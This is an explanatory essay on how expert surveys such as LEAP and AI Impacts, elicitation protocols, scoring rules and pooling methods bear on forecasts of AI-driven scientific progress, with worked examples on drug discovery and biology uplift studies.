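# Expert Forecasts and Expert–Novice Comparisons as Evidence about AI-Driven Scientific Progress

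## What is being forecast, and who is asked

Forecasts of AI-driven scientific progress are estimates of how much AI will speed up discovery, in which fields, and by when. They rest largely on two kinds of evidence. Some organisations ask people who know a subject or have a good record at prediction to estimate probabilities. Other researchers compare AI models, or untrained people using those models, with human experts on the same tasks. Many of the best comparisons come from biology.

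Even within biology, the comparisons can seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices (people with little or no training in the field) access to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. These novices outscored experts on three of the four computer-based tests that had expert scores. In Active Site's laboratory trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 5% of novices with models and 7% of those with only the internet completed every core task, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both teams used models from around mid-2025, so a difference in model generation does not explain the different results. A forecaster of AI's effect on biology has to decide what each result means and whether either bears on her question.

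### Four quantities

Much of the confusion goes away once forecasters name the quantity they are forecasting. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's *benchmark score* is its result on one. *Uplift* is the improvement in people's performance that access to a model causes, measured against a stated control such as internet-only access. *Project output* is what a finished piece of research yields, such as a proof or a compound that works. The *pace of a field* is the rate at which all its projects together add to knowledge, including the many that don't use AI.

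Each needs its own forecasting question. The benchmark and project questions below are based on ones from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey in full. The other two questions are illustrations.

| Quantity | Example question | Form of the answer |
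|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | What is the highest accuracy that any AI model will have reached by 1 January 2028 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems? | Percentage of problems |
| Uplift | If Active Site repeats its laboratory trial with 2027 models, by what factor will access to them multiply the share of novices who complete all the core tasks? | Ratio of two completion rates |
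| Project output | Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040? | Probability |
| Pace of a field | How many new medicines will the US Food and Drug Administration approve in 2035, compared with its yearly average for 2015–2024? | Ratio of two counts |

A sound answer to one of these may be nearly useless for the next. On ChemBench, a benchmark of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, the best models beat the average human expert, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), while frontier models scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research. ReplicationBench is closer to a research project than a quiz is, but someone else has already chosen the problem and shown that it has an answer.

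Even if AI speeds up individual projects, the pace of a field also depends on everything that AI does not speed up. In its chapter on science, Stanford HAI gives the example of drug discovery, where AI systems can propose large numbers of candidate molecules but clinical trials remain costly and take years. Suppose that finding a candidate takes two years and testing it takes eight. A model that found candidates instantly might greatly impress chemists, but it would cut the total only from ten years to eight.

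Questions that seem to measure the pace of scientific progress often measure something else. For example, LEAP asked what share of physics, materials science and medicine papers in 2030 will be "AI-engaged", meaning that the abstract contains at least one keyword for contemporary AI methods. That share measures adoption of AI. LEAP also asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs will come from drugs that AI helped to discover. This is closer to measuring progress, but the share could rise to 100% even if the number of new drugs reaching patients did not increase.

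Dates cause the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists from when people use it widely and when its effects appear in productivity or labour markets. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The lag for software may be much shorter, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will arrive and economists mostly forecast its effects, so the two groups can give dates fifteen years apart without disagreeing. Wording alone can also produce large gaps. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the paper, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

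Respondents can also answer with a different quantity from the one requested. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each description as the best match. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that it happens. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably given the chance of each scenario instead of the percentage of panellists. These can differ a lot. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects the panel to recognise it if it happens, should think it most likely that almost nobody will pick "rapid". The LEAP team changed the wording of its document but maintained that its main findings stand.

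### The people who give the estimates

A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field in question. For a forecast about virology, that could be a virologist, who knows which steps of a project take the most time and which results her colleagues would believe, but may know little about how fast AI models are improving. AI researchers are also domain experts, but in AI. They can judge what the next models might do, and those inside the leading companies have seen systems that the public has not, but few of them have laboratory experience such as maintaining a cell culture. Economists know how slowly firms and institutions tend to adopt new technology.

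LEAP's expert panel had 339 people over its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It had no category for biologists, chemists or physicists, although one of those surveys dealt with AI in scientific discovery. That looks like a real gap for a question about drug sales in 2040, because no group was chosen for its understanding of clinical trials.

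Who accepts the invitation also matters. Of the experts LEAP invited, 18% worked at top AI laboratories, compared with 8% of those who responded. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the main results hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

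Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most of LEAP's 60 superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They rely more on habits than on subject knowledge. They look up how often similar things have happened, split a question into parts, and revise their forecasts in small steps. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. Superforecasters are weaker on questions that depend on technical details they cannot check.

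The roughly 1,400 Americans in the public sample probably know little about protein design, but they do know whether they use AI at work and whether they would want to, which is useful for forecasting adoption. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist 10% of US work hours in 2030, compared with the experts' median of 18%.

AI systems now make forecasts too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that professional forecasters outperformed the best bots, but not by a statistically significant margin. However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI systems' skill on conditional and causal questions as unproven.

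### Answering a field's questions and forecasting the field

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock wondered what the word "expert" meant if experts could differ so much. He collected checkable political and economic forecasts from a wide range of experts and waited to see how accurate they were. Harford writes that the specialists in Tetlock's 2005 book were no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

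The experts were still the right people to ask about the terms of an arms treaty. But a question like that already has an answer, and a professional who gets it wrong usually finds out soon. Whether a forecast about a field comes true also depends on money, regulators, rival projects and luck, and the feedback arrives years later, if anyone kept a record of the prediction.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, questioned whether its own respondents could forecast AI progress well, and was cautiously hopeful. It argued that although single breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, and experts could use similar regularities in AI. It also noted that pooling many forecasts tends to beat picking one forecaster at random. Both points are fair, but they give little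 reason to prefer experts, since anyone with the data can extend a trend line and pooling also helps generalists.

When a model, or a novice with a model, beats virologists on virology questions, the result measures skill at answering those questions. It does not show that the virologists are poor judges of where virology is heading, or that the model is a good one. People who can answer questions about a field may also forecast its results badly. Active Site reports that its laboratory result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect, though those experts could presumably have answered plenty of questions about cloning DNA.

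### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability forecast states how likely an event is. A single outcome rarely shows whether the forecast was good, since events that deserve a 20% forecast should still happen one time in five. Over many forecasts, one can check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The same check works for confidence in answers. When participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they were 100% sure, their accuracy averaged about 45% with models and 35% without, compared with the 100% that perfect calibration would require.

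The usual way to score a single forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 20% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles all these figures.)

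Squaring the error has a useful consequence. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q*. The forecaster's score is then, on average,

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She cannot change the second term on the right, and the first is zero only if she states *p* = *q*. If the true chance is 20%, an honest forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average, while a forecast of 0% scores 0.20 and one of 50% scores 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if it rewards people for reporting what they believe in this way. LEAP ties its accuracy prizes to proper scoring rules for that reason.

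A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't. If two of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who gave those two events 100% and the rest 0% is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a perfect score of 0.

Forecasts can be scored only after their outcomes are known, which for a 2040 forecast means waiting until 2040. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented change.

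### Medians and ranges

For the many questions whose answer is an amount, LEAP usually asks each person for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. An expert whose median is 18% thinks the true figure is equally likely to land above or below 18%. If her 25th percentile is 9%, she sees a one-in-four chance that it lands below 9%. The range between her 25th and 75th percentiles therefore holds only half of her probability. If she is well calibrated, outcomes should fall outside such ranges half the time, though readers tend to treat them as safe bounds.

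With a whole panel there are several ranges to choose from. On the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, where the median expert forecast was 18%, Murphy and colleagues report three:

- 9% to 28%: the median of the experts' 25th percentiles and the median of their 75th percentiles. This indicates how unsure a typical expert is.
- 9% to 30%: the middle half of the experts' medians. This shows how far they disagree with one another.
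- 7.3% to 34.6%: the middle half of a pooled distribution, which mixes all the individual ones and so contains both the doubt and the disagreement.

The range of disagreement between experts and the range of individual doubt nearly coincide here by accident. If every expert had given 18% as the median and kept the same personal doubts, the range of disagreement would have shrunk to zero without changing the range of individual doubt.

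The median forecast on a yes-or-no question can also hide wide disagreement about what AI can do. In 2025 the median expert put the chance of the Millennium Prize event by 2040 at 60%, but a quarter of the panel put it above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

### Two routes to a forecast

In one approach, organisers first write a question and its resolution criteria (the rules that will decide the answer) and choose whom to ask. They give the forecasters background information, collect probabilities or percentiles with written reasons, and combine the replies, often by taking the median. When the resolution date arrives, they score each forecaster.

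The other route starts with a test. Researchers pick tasks and establish an expert baseline, the score that human experts reach under stated conditions. They either run a standalone model, one that answers without a human user working on the task, or give models to some novices and not to others. The result is a measured difference on those tasks under those conditions. To turn it into a forecast about science, someone has to judge how closely the tasks resemble research, how much of a project they cover and what else limits progress in the field. The trial doesn't measure these things, so the forecast depends on a judgement that is usually an expert's and often was never written down as a probability.

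Forecasts and test results are connected in more than one way. Test results determine whether some forecasts were right. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in 2026, LEAP asked its panellists about progress on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete. Test results also inform forecasts. With its FrontierMath question, LEAP showed panellists the best score to date, 19% in April 2025. Conditional forecasts link the two by design. Before a trial, the organisers ask what the panel would believe about the larger question if the trial found a large effect, and if it found none.

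The overlap makes it easy to count evidence twice. If the panellists had read about a benchmark result when they gave their estimates, their median already reflects it, and a reader who then raises the median because of that result counts it again.

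## How an expert's estimate is elicited

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from people with relevant knowledge. The experts privately give numerical estimates for a question whose answer can be checked, which makes it clearer what event they have in mind and how sure they are. If a few chemists were simply asked what AI will do for drug discovery, their answers might be well informed, but they could refer to different events and leave each chemist's confidence unclear. Many procedures also train the experts beforehand, show them each other's answers and let them revise their own.

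### Choosing the experts

LEAP's organisers wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of heavily cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, people who had worked on leading models or at well-funded AI companies, and research staff at think tanks. They also asked invitees to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which led to another 172 invitations.

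Most people on such lists never answer. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on LEAP's full list, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey, as did 96 of the 881 policy specialists (11%). LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, which probably appeals more to a think-tank researcher than to an engineer at a leading AI company.

Low response distorts a median only if the people who decline would have answered differently, which is sometimes the case. Murphy and colleagues cite a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which experts in theoretical AI were more likely to respond and more likely to worry about AI's effects. Repeated surveys also lose respondents. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% before the third. If the median moves between waves, the organisers have to check whether individuals changed their minds or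 whether the optimists stopped replying.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

Two experts who expect the same future could give opposite answers to the question "Will AI transform drug discovery by 2035?" One might say yes because nearly every chemist will be using AI, while the other might say no because patients will get no more new medicines than before.

Replacing "transform" with something countable can still produce a poor question. If the question is whether the US Food and Drug Administration will have approved an AI-discovered drug by the end of 2035, a single approval would make the answer yes, and hardly anyone would call one drug a transformation. If the question is what percentage of the drugs approved in 2035 will be AI-discovered, the answer would mostly reflect how companies found drugs in the early 2020s. According to the background notes LEAP gave its panellists,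 the average time from the start of human trials to approval is 10.5 years, so most drugs approved in 2035 would have entered trials around 2025.

A more useful target is whether the drugs that AI finds are any better. Human trials run in three phases, and Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients. According to the figures in LEAP's notes, AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I at a rate of 80–90%, well above the historical average, but had passed Phase II at about 40%, which is nothing special. If AI were transforming discovery, the Phase II figure ought to rise. That suggests this question:

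> What percentage of the AI-discovered drug candidates that complete a Phase II trial between 1 January 2031 and 31 December 2033 will have begun a Phase III trial by 31 December 2035?

The resolution criteria have to cover what the question leaves unspecified. A candidate could count as AI-discovered if its developer had stated publicly, before the Phase II trial began, that a machine-learning model designed or selected the molecule. Without that deadline, a company could credit AI only for its successes. The organisers would take trial dates from the US government's public register, ask three independent specialists to settle doubtful cases by majority vote, and cancel the question if fewer than 30 candidates qualified.

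This version can be resolved, but it leaves out speed, cost and the number of medicines that reach patients, each of which would need its own question.

Judgement is hard to remove completely from a forecasting question. LEAP's question about the share of new drug sales counts a drug if its developers made significant use of AI in a process that would probably not have occurred without post-2022 capabilities. Nobody can observe what the company would have done otherwise, so if LEAP's staff cannot decide, LEAP will ask at least five specialists. Vetting can also miss ambiguous wording. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons from their analysis because respondents had read it in opposite ways.

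Experts sometimes find a question easier to answer in parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) cites the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke a nuclear accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined them. The same method can be used to estimate the chance that an AI-discovered drug entering trials gets through all three phases. With the Phase I and Phase II success rates above (85% and 40%) and a historical Phase III rate of 58%, the chance would be about 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.58 = 20%. With a Phase I rate of 50%, which is within the historical range, it would be about 12%.

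The multiplication works only if each figure is conditional on the steps before it. AI might get more molecules through Phase I by picking ones that are safe but ineffective, which would lower the Phase II rate. The Phase I rate is also based on only 24 molecules. Finally, someone has to know the steps in advance, as Jackson and colleagues warn when they discuss applying such methods to AI systems. This is possible for clinical trials, where the steps are well known, but not for an invention that no one has thought of yet.

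### Turning a belief into numbers

Training usually consists of explaining percentiles and giving the experts practice questions whose answers the organisers already know. An expert who sees the truth land outside her ranges again and again has a reason to widen them. (Organisers can also use such questions to weight the experts.)

Facilitators commonly ask for an amount as three figures, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Suppose an expert answers the Phase II question with 30%, 42% and 60%. Her upper figure means she sees only a 5% chance of a result above 60%. A facilitator can test this by asking her to choose between two imaginary bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the result exceeds 60%, and the second if she draws a red ball from a bag with 5 red balls and 95 white ones. If she prefers the first bet, she thinks the chance is higher than 5%, so her upper figure is too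 low.

The ranges people give are usually too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time. In most of the studies, the ranges missed about 30% of the time. Asking people to be careful does not help much, but changing the format can. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), found that people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when they had to give a range for a fixed one.

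The organisers then convert all the ranges to the same confidence level. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 42% and be 70% confident that the answer lies between 35% and 50%. As a rule of thumb, the organisers can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/70, which gives a rough 90% range of 33% to 52%.

Another common error is anchoring, in which people start from whatever number is in front of them and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Many facilitators ask for the extremes first because an expert who begins with her best guess tends to build a narrow range around it.

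Background data can also anchor experts' estimates, although experts need some. LEAP told panellists that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the same research implied about 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 might have been higher if panellists had seen the later figure, but no group saw it, so there is no way to tell.

The response scale can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

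LEAP's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are easier to think about than the 5th and 95th but give little information about extremes. Two experts might both answer 9%, 18% and 28%, even if one thinks 40% is nearly impossible and the other gives 80% a real chance. Murphy and colleagues fit a standard curve through each expert's three points to get a complete distribution, and caution that the results are less reliable in the tails. LEAP's estimate of a one-in-twenty outcome depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

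Percentiles need a different scoring rule from the Brier score. For the percentile *τ* (0.25 for the 25th), a forecast *x* and an outcome *y*, LEAP's rule amounts to:

Penalty = *τ*(*y* − *x*) if the outcome is above the forecast

Penalty = (1 − *τ*)(*x* − *y*) if the outcome is below the forecast

Suppose someone gives 20% as her 25th percentile. She loses 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points if the outcome is 30%, and 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points if it is 10%. The penalty for being too high is three times the penalty for being too low by the same amount, so she does best on average by naming a number that she thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below. The rule is proper, like the Brier score, but Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people into extreme forecasts, since a cautious one rarely comes first.

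LEAP also collects written reasons, which averaged 92 words per expert forecast, and awards prizes for the best. Organisers can use the reasons to spot people who misread the question. LEAP uses written answers to build later questions too. In its first survey it asked an open question about the limitations of AI systems, and in its second it turned the common answers into a list for panellists to forecast.

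### Feedback and revision

Procedures differ considerably in what happens after experts give their private estimates. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s to draw on a group's judgment without letting the loudest or most senior member dominate. IDEA adds discussion but keeps the final answers private. The Sheffield method, SHELF, ends with a single answer shared by the experts.

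| Step | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Often dozens or hundreds of experts, working remotely | A smaller and deliberately varied group, remote or in person | Usually fewer than ten experts and a trained facilitator |
| Private estimates | Ratings, dates or probabilities, depending on the study | Lowest, highest and best guess, with a confidence level | Plausible limits, then usually the median and quartiles |
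| Feedback | A summary of the group's answers, often with anonymous reasons | Each person's estimates, without names | Each person's estimates, drawn as curves |
| Discussion | None, or written comments only | Open, to share evidence and clear up wording | Led by the facilitator, aiming at agreement |
| Revision | Further rounds until answers settle or the organisers stop | A second private estimate | One curve that the group agrees on |
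| Result | Usually the group median | Usually the average of the second estimates | The agreed curve |

In SHELF, the facilitator asks the experts to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This is easier than agreeing on a personal opinion, which SHELF does not require, but a persuasive expert or a clumsy facilitator can still pull the group towards one view.

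Because Delphi participants don't talk to each other, they can give the same estimate while imagining very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged 18 of the risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if business continued as usual. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. An expert thinking of an expensive cyberattack and one thinking of a pandemic could therefore settle on the same number. A short discussion might reveal this difference, which another round of statistics would not.

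Tests of these methods are mostly encouraging but limited. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) counted the results of studies that compared Delphi with other group methods. Delphi did better than averaging separate estimates in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

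Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* by asking 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion followed by a second estimate improved them further. SHELF is harder to test because each workshop takes so much effort. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2021) compared it with two mathematical ways of combining experts' estimates for a clinical trial, and SHELF did best. The comparison covered only one elicitation with one set of experts, so it can't establish a general ranking.

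None of these tests involved forecasts of AI progress a decade ahead. The argument for structured elicitation still applies fairly well to such forecasts, since discussion clears up misread questions in any subject. Feedback is less clearly useful when every expert relies on the same few public trends, because their estimates may all be wrong in the same direction.

LEAP uses none of the three. Panellists can edit their answers for a short time after each survey opens, but they do not discuss a question and then answer it again. This keeps the estimates independent and makes monthly surveys of hundreds of people feasible, but misunderstandings go unnoticed until someone reads the written reasons. LEAP plans to repeat some questions yearly, which is useful for tracking opinion but comes too late to correct the original answers.

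### What wording did to the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 survey (738 respondents) and the 2023 survey (2,778 respondents) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gave random subsets of respondents different question wordings, so the surveys also test how wording affects the answers.

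Half of the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within fixed numbers of years, for example 10, 20 and 50. The others gave the number of years until that probability would reach fixed levels of 10%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so they should agree.

The format of a question can change an expert's estimate. The 2023 survey gave some respondents fixed years and asked how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by then. It gave others fixed probabilities and asked for the year. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, in 2057, and the second put it 17 years away, in 2040. The 2016 and 2022 editions showed the same pattern. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats, and a different mix would have moved it by years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift forecasts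 by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

Changing the definition had a far larger effect. Some respondents said when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others said when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These are the years in which the average reached 50%:

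| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The date forecast for every job should therefore not be much later than the date for every task. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a gap, but both groups in the survey were told to "think feasibility, not adoption".

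Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, and mention other differences between the questions. Only respondents who got the task question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons and the hardest job they could come up with may well have made them reluctant to name an early date.

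Comparisons over time are more reliable than the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2023, the two dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years, to 2047 and 2116, with the question wording unchanged. This is decent evidence that researchers' expectations had shifted, but much weaker evidence for either specific date.

### LEAP's scenario question

The disputed LEAP question asked panellists to forecast how the panel would vote on three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes good literature reviews, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. In the moderate scenario, research teams use automated laboratories to make fast but incremental advances. In the rapid scenario, autonomous AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months.

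Murphy and colleagues had treated the average shares (23% for rapid progress, 28% for slow) as probabilities, and a small example shows why the two differ. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90 of 100 panellists to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20 enthusiasts to choose it anyway. Three different numbers now describe her view:

- Her probability of rapid progress is 30%.
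- The average share that she expects is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%.
- The single most likely share is 20%.

LEAP scores forecasts of this kind by squared error, so her best answer is 41%. Her best answer would equal her 30% probability of rapid progress if she expected the whole panel to choose "rapid" when progress was rapid and nobody to choose it otherwise. Few respondents can have worked this out during the survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had answered the wrong question.

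The same answer can also come from opposite beliefs. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and expects the panel to be unanimous either way, should answer 50%. Someone who is certain that progress will be ambiguous and will split the panel evenly should also answer 50%.

In its corrected text, the Forecasting Research Institute says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. This describes the question accurately, but respondents may not have understood it that way. Nobody knows how many of them gave their own probabilities instead, and for those who did, the original description was closer to the truth.

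Another weakness of the scenarios as evidence about science is that each one combines research with novels, songs, holiday bookings, taxis and household robots. A panellist who expects astonishing progress in chemistry but clumsy robots has to choose the scenario that fits best overall, so readers can infer very little from her choice about what she expects in chemistry.

The institute asked its forecasters to predict how the panel would vote so that it could score them. No statistical office will announce whether AI progress was "rapid", but a vote of the panel gives the organisers a result to score against. The institute also argued that a whole panel's judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's. A panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a sensible forecast of how his colleagues will vote.

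There are other ways to handle a question that no outside fact can settle. LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of electricity or the wheel, told panellists that the question would never be resolved, and offered prizes for good reasoning. Reciprocal scoring instead rewards each forecaster for predicting another group's median forecast, which gives them a reason to think carefully long before 2040. But it can penalise someone who knows something the others don't, because a more accurate answer may be further from the other group's median.

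The simplest remedy for the scenarios is to ask panellists first for their own probability of each scenario and then for a forecast of the vote. The institute could score the vote forecasts in 2030 and leave the probabilities unscored.

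## How estimates are combined and weighted

Suppose three chemists put the chance that an AI-designed antibiotic will be on sale by 2035 at 5%, 20% and 60%. The organisers could report all three figures, but most readers want one number for the panel. Common methods of combining the estimates give results from 12% to 28%.

### Simple pooling rules

The *mean* of the three forecasts is 28.3%. On the Brier score it comes with a guarantee:

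Average score of the forecasters = score of their mean + variance of their forecasts

If the antibiotic never arrives, the chemists score 0.134 on average and the mean of their forecasts scores 0.080. If it does arrive, the figures are 0.568 and 0.514. The mean's score is lower by 0.054 in both cases, so using the mean is better on average than picking a chemist at random, though the best of the three may still beat it.

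The *median* is 20%. If the most optimistic chemist had misread the question and answered 99%, the mean would have risen to 41% and the median would not have changed. This makes the median useful in large panels, where someone is likely to misread the question. Taking the median improved accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT). But the median is also unaffected by how extreme an answer is when it comes from someone who knows something the others don't.

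The *geometric mean of odds* combines forecasts expressed as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The chemists' odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.270, which is a probability of 0.270/1.270 = 21.3%. Using odds ensures that the combined probabilities of the event happening and not happening add up to 1. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that the geometric mean of the probabilities 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.10. The same calculation for the chance that the event doesn't happen also gives about 0.10. With odds, both are 50%.

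The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to answers near zero. If the most sceptical chemist had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would have fallen only to 26.7%, but the geometric mean of odds would have fallen to 6.7%. Such a large drop is reasonable if she has strong evidence for 0.1%, but not if she only meant "very unlikely".

*Extremising* moves a pooled forecast further from 50%. Organisers take the logarithm of the pooled odds and multiply it by a number greater than 1. With a multiplier of 1.5, the chemists' 21.3% becomes 12.3%.

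The right multiplier depends on how much information the forecasters share. Suppose the chemists began with the same estimate and then looked at evidence. If they all saw the same evidence and read it slightly differently, averaging their log-odds is enough and the multiplier should be 1. If each saw completely separate evidence, all of it should be added together under Bayes' rule, but averaging keeps only a third of it. The multiplier should then be 3, which gives a panel estimate of 1.9%. Choosing 1.5 means guessing that their evidence overlaps a lot but not entirely.

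This calculation also assumes that the chemists began at 50%. If they began at 10%, a pooled forecast of 21.3% means the evidence raised their estimates on balance, so extremising should raise the forecast further. Multiplying the pooled forecast's distance from 10% (in log-odds) by 1.5 gives about 30%. Many questions about scientific breakthroughs have low base rates, so extremising away from 50% may move the forecast in the wrong direction.

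| Rule | Panel forecast | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28.3% | One forecaster probably has the right picture, and nobody knows which |
| Median | 20% | Forecasters have similar information, and some extreme answers are mistakes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21.3% | Forecasters share their evidence and differ in how strongly they read it |
| The same, with log-odds multiplied by 1.5 | 12.3% | Each forecaster has some evidence the others lack, and all began at 50% |

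People who forecast AI progress mostly read the same model announcements and benchmark results, which is a reason to extremise their combined forecast (move it closer to 0% or 100%) little or not at all. Extremising would be easier to justify for a panel of a virologist, a chip engineer and a drug regulator, because each would know things the others don't.

Averaging the end points of experts' ranges can make the combined range too narrow. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range, and both experts think the true value is very unlikely to fall there. Averaging the two probability distributions instead spreads the forecast over both ranges. Ranges made by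 averaging percentiles failed a calibration test in 18 of the 33 expert panels that Colson and Cooke reviewed.

LEAP's range of 9% to 28% for AI-assisted work hours has a similar weakness if readers treat it as the panel's forecast. The wider pooled range better represents that forecast.

Pooling whole distributions can improve single-number forecasts too. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, the average of their medians was 533 and the true figure was 200. The median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such estimates, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from pooling distributions equally. (LEAP takes the median of the medians, which a few huge answers affect much less.)

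### Cooke's classical model

All these rules treat the experts equally. The classical model, which Roger Cooke began publishing in 1987, gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*. These are questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the procedure.

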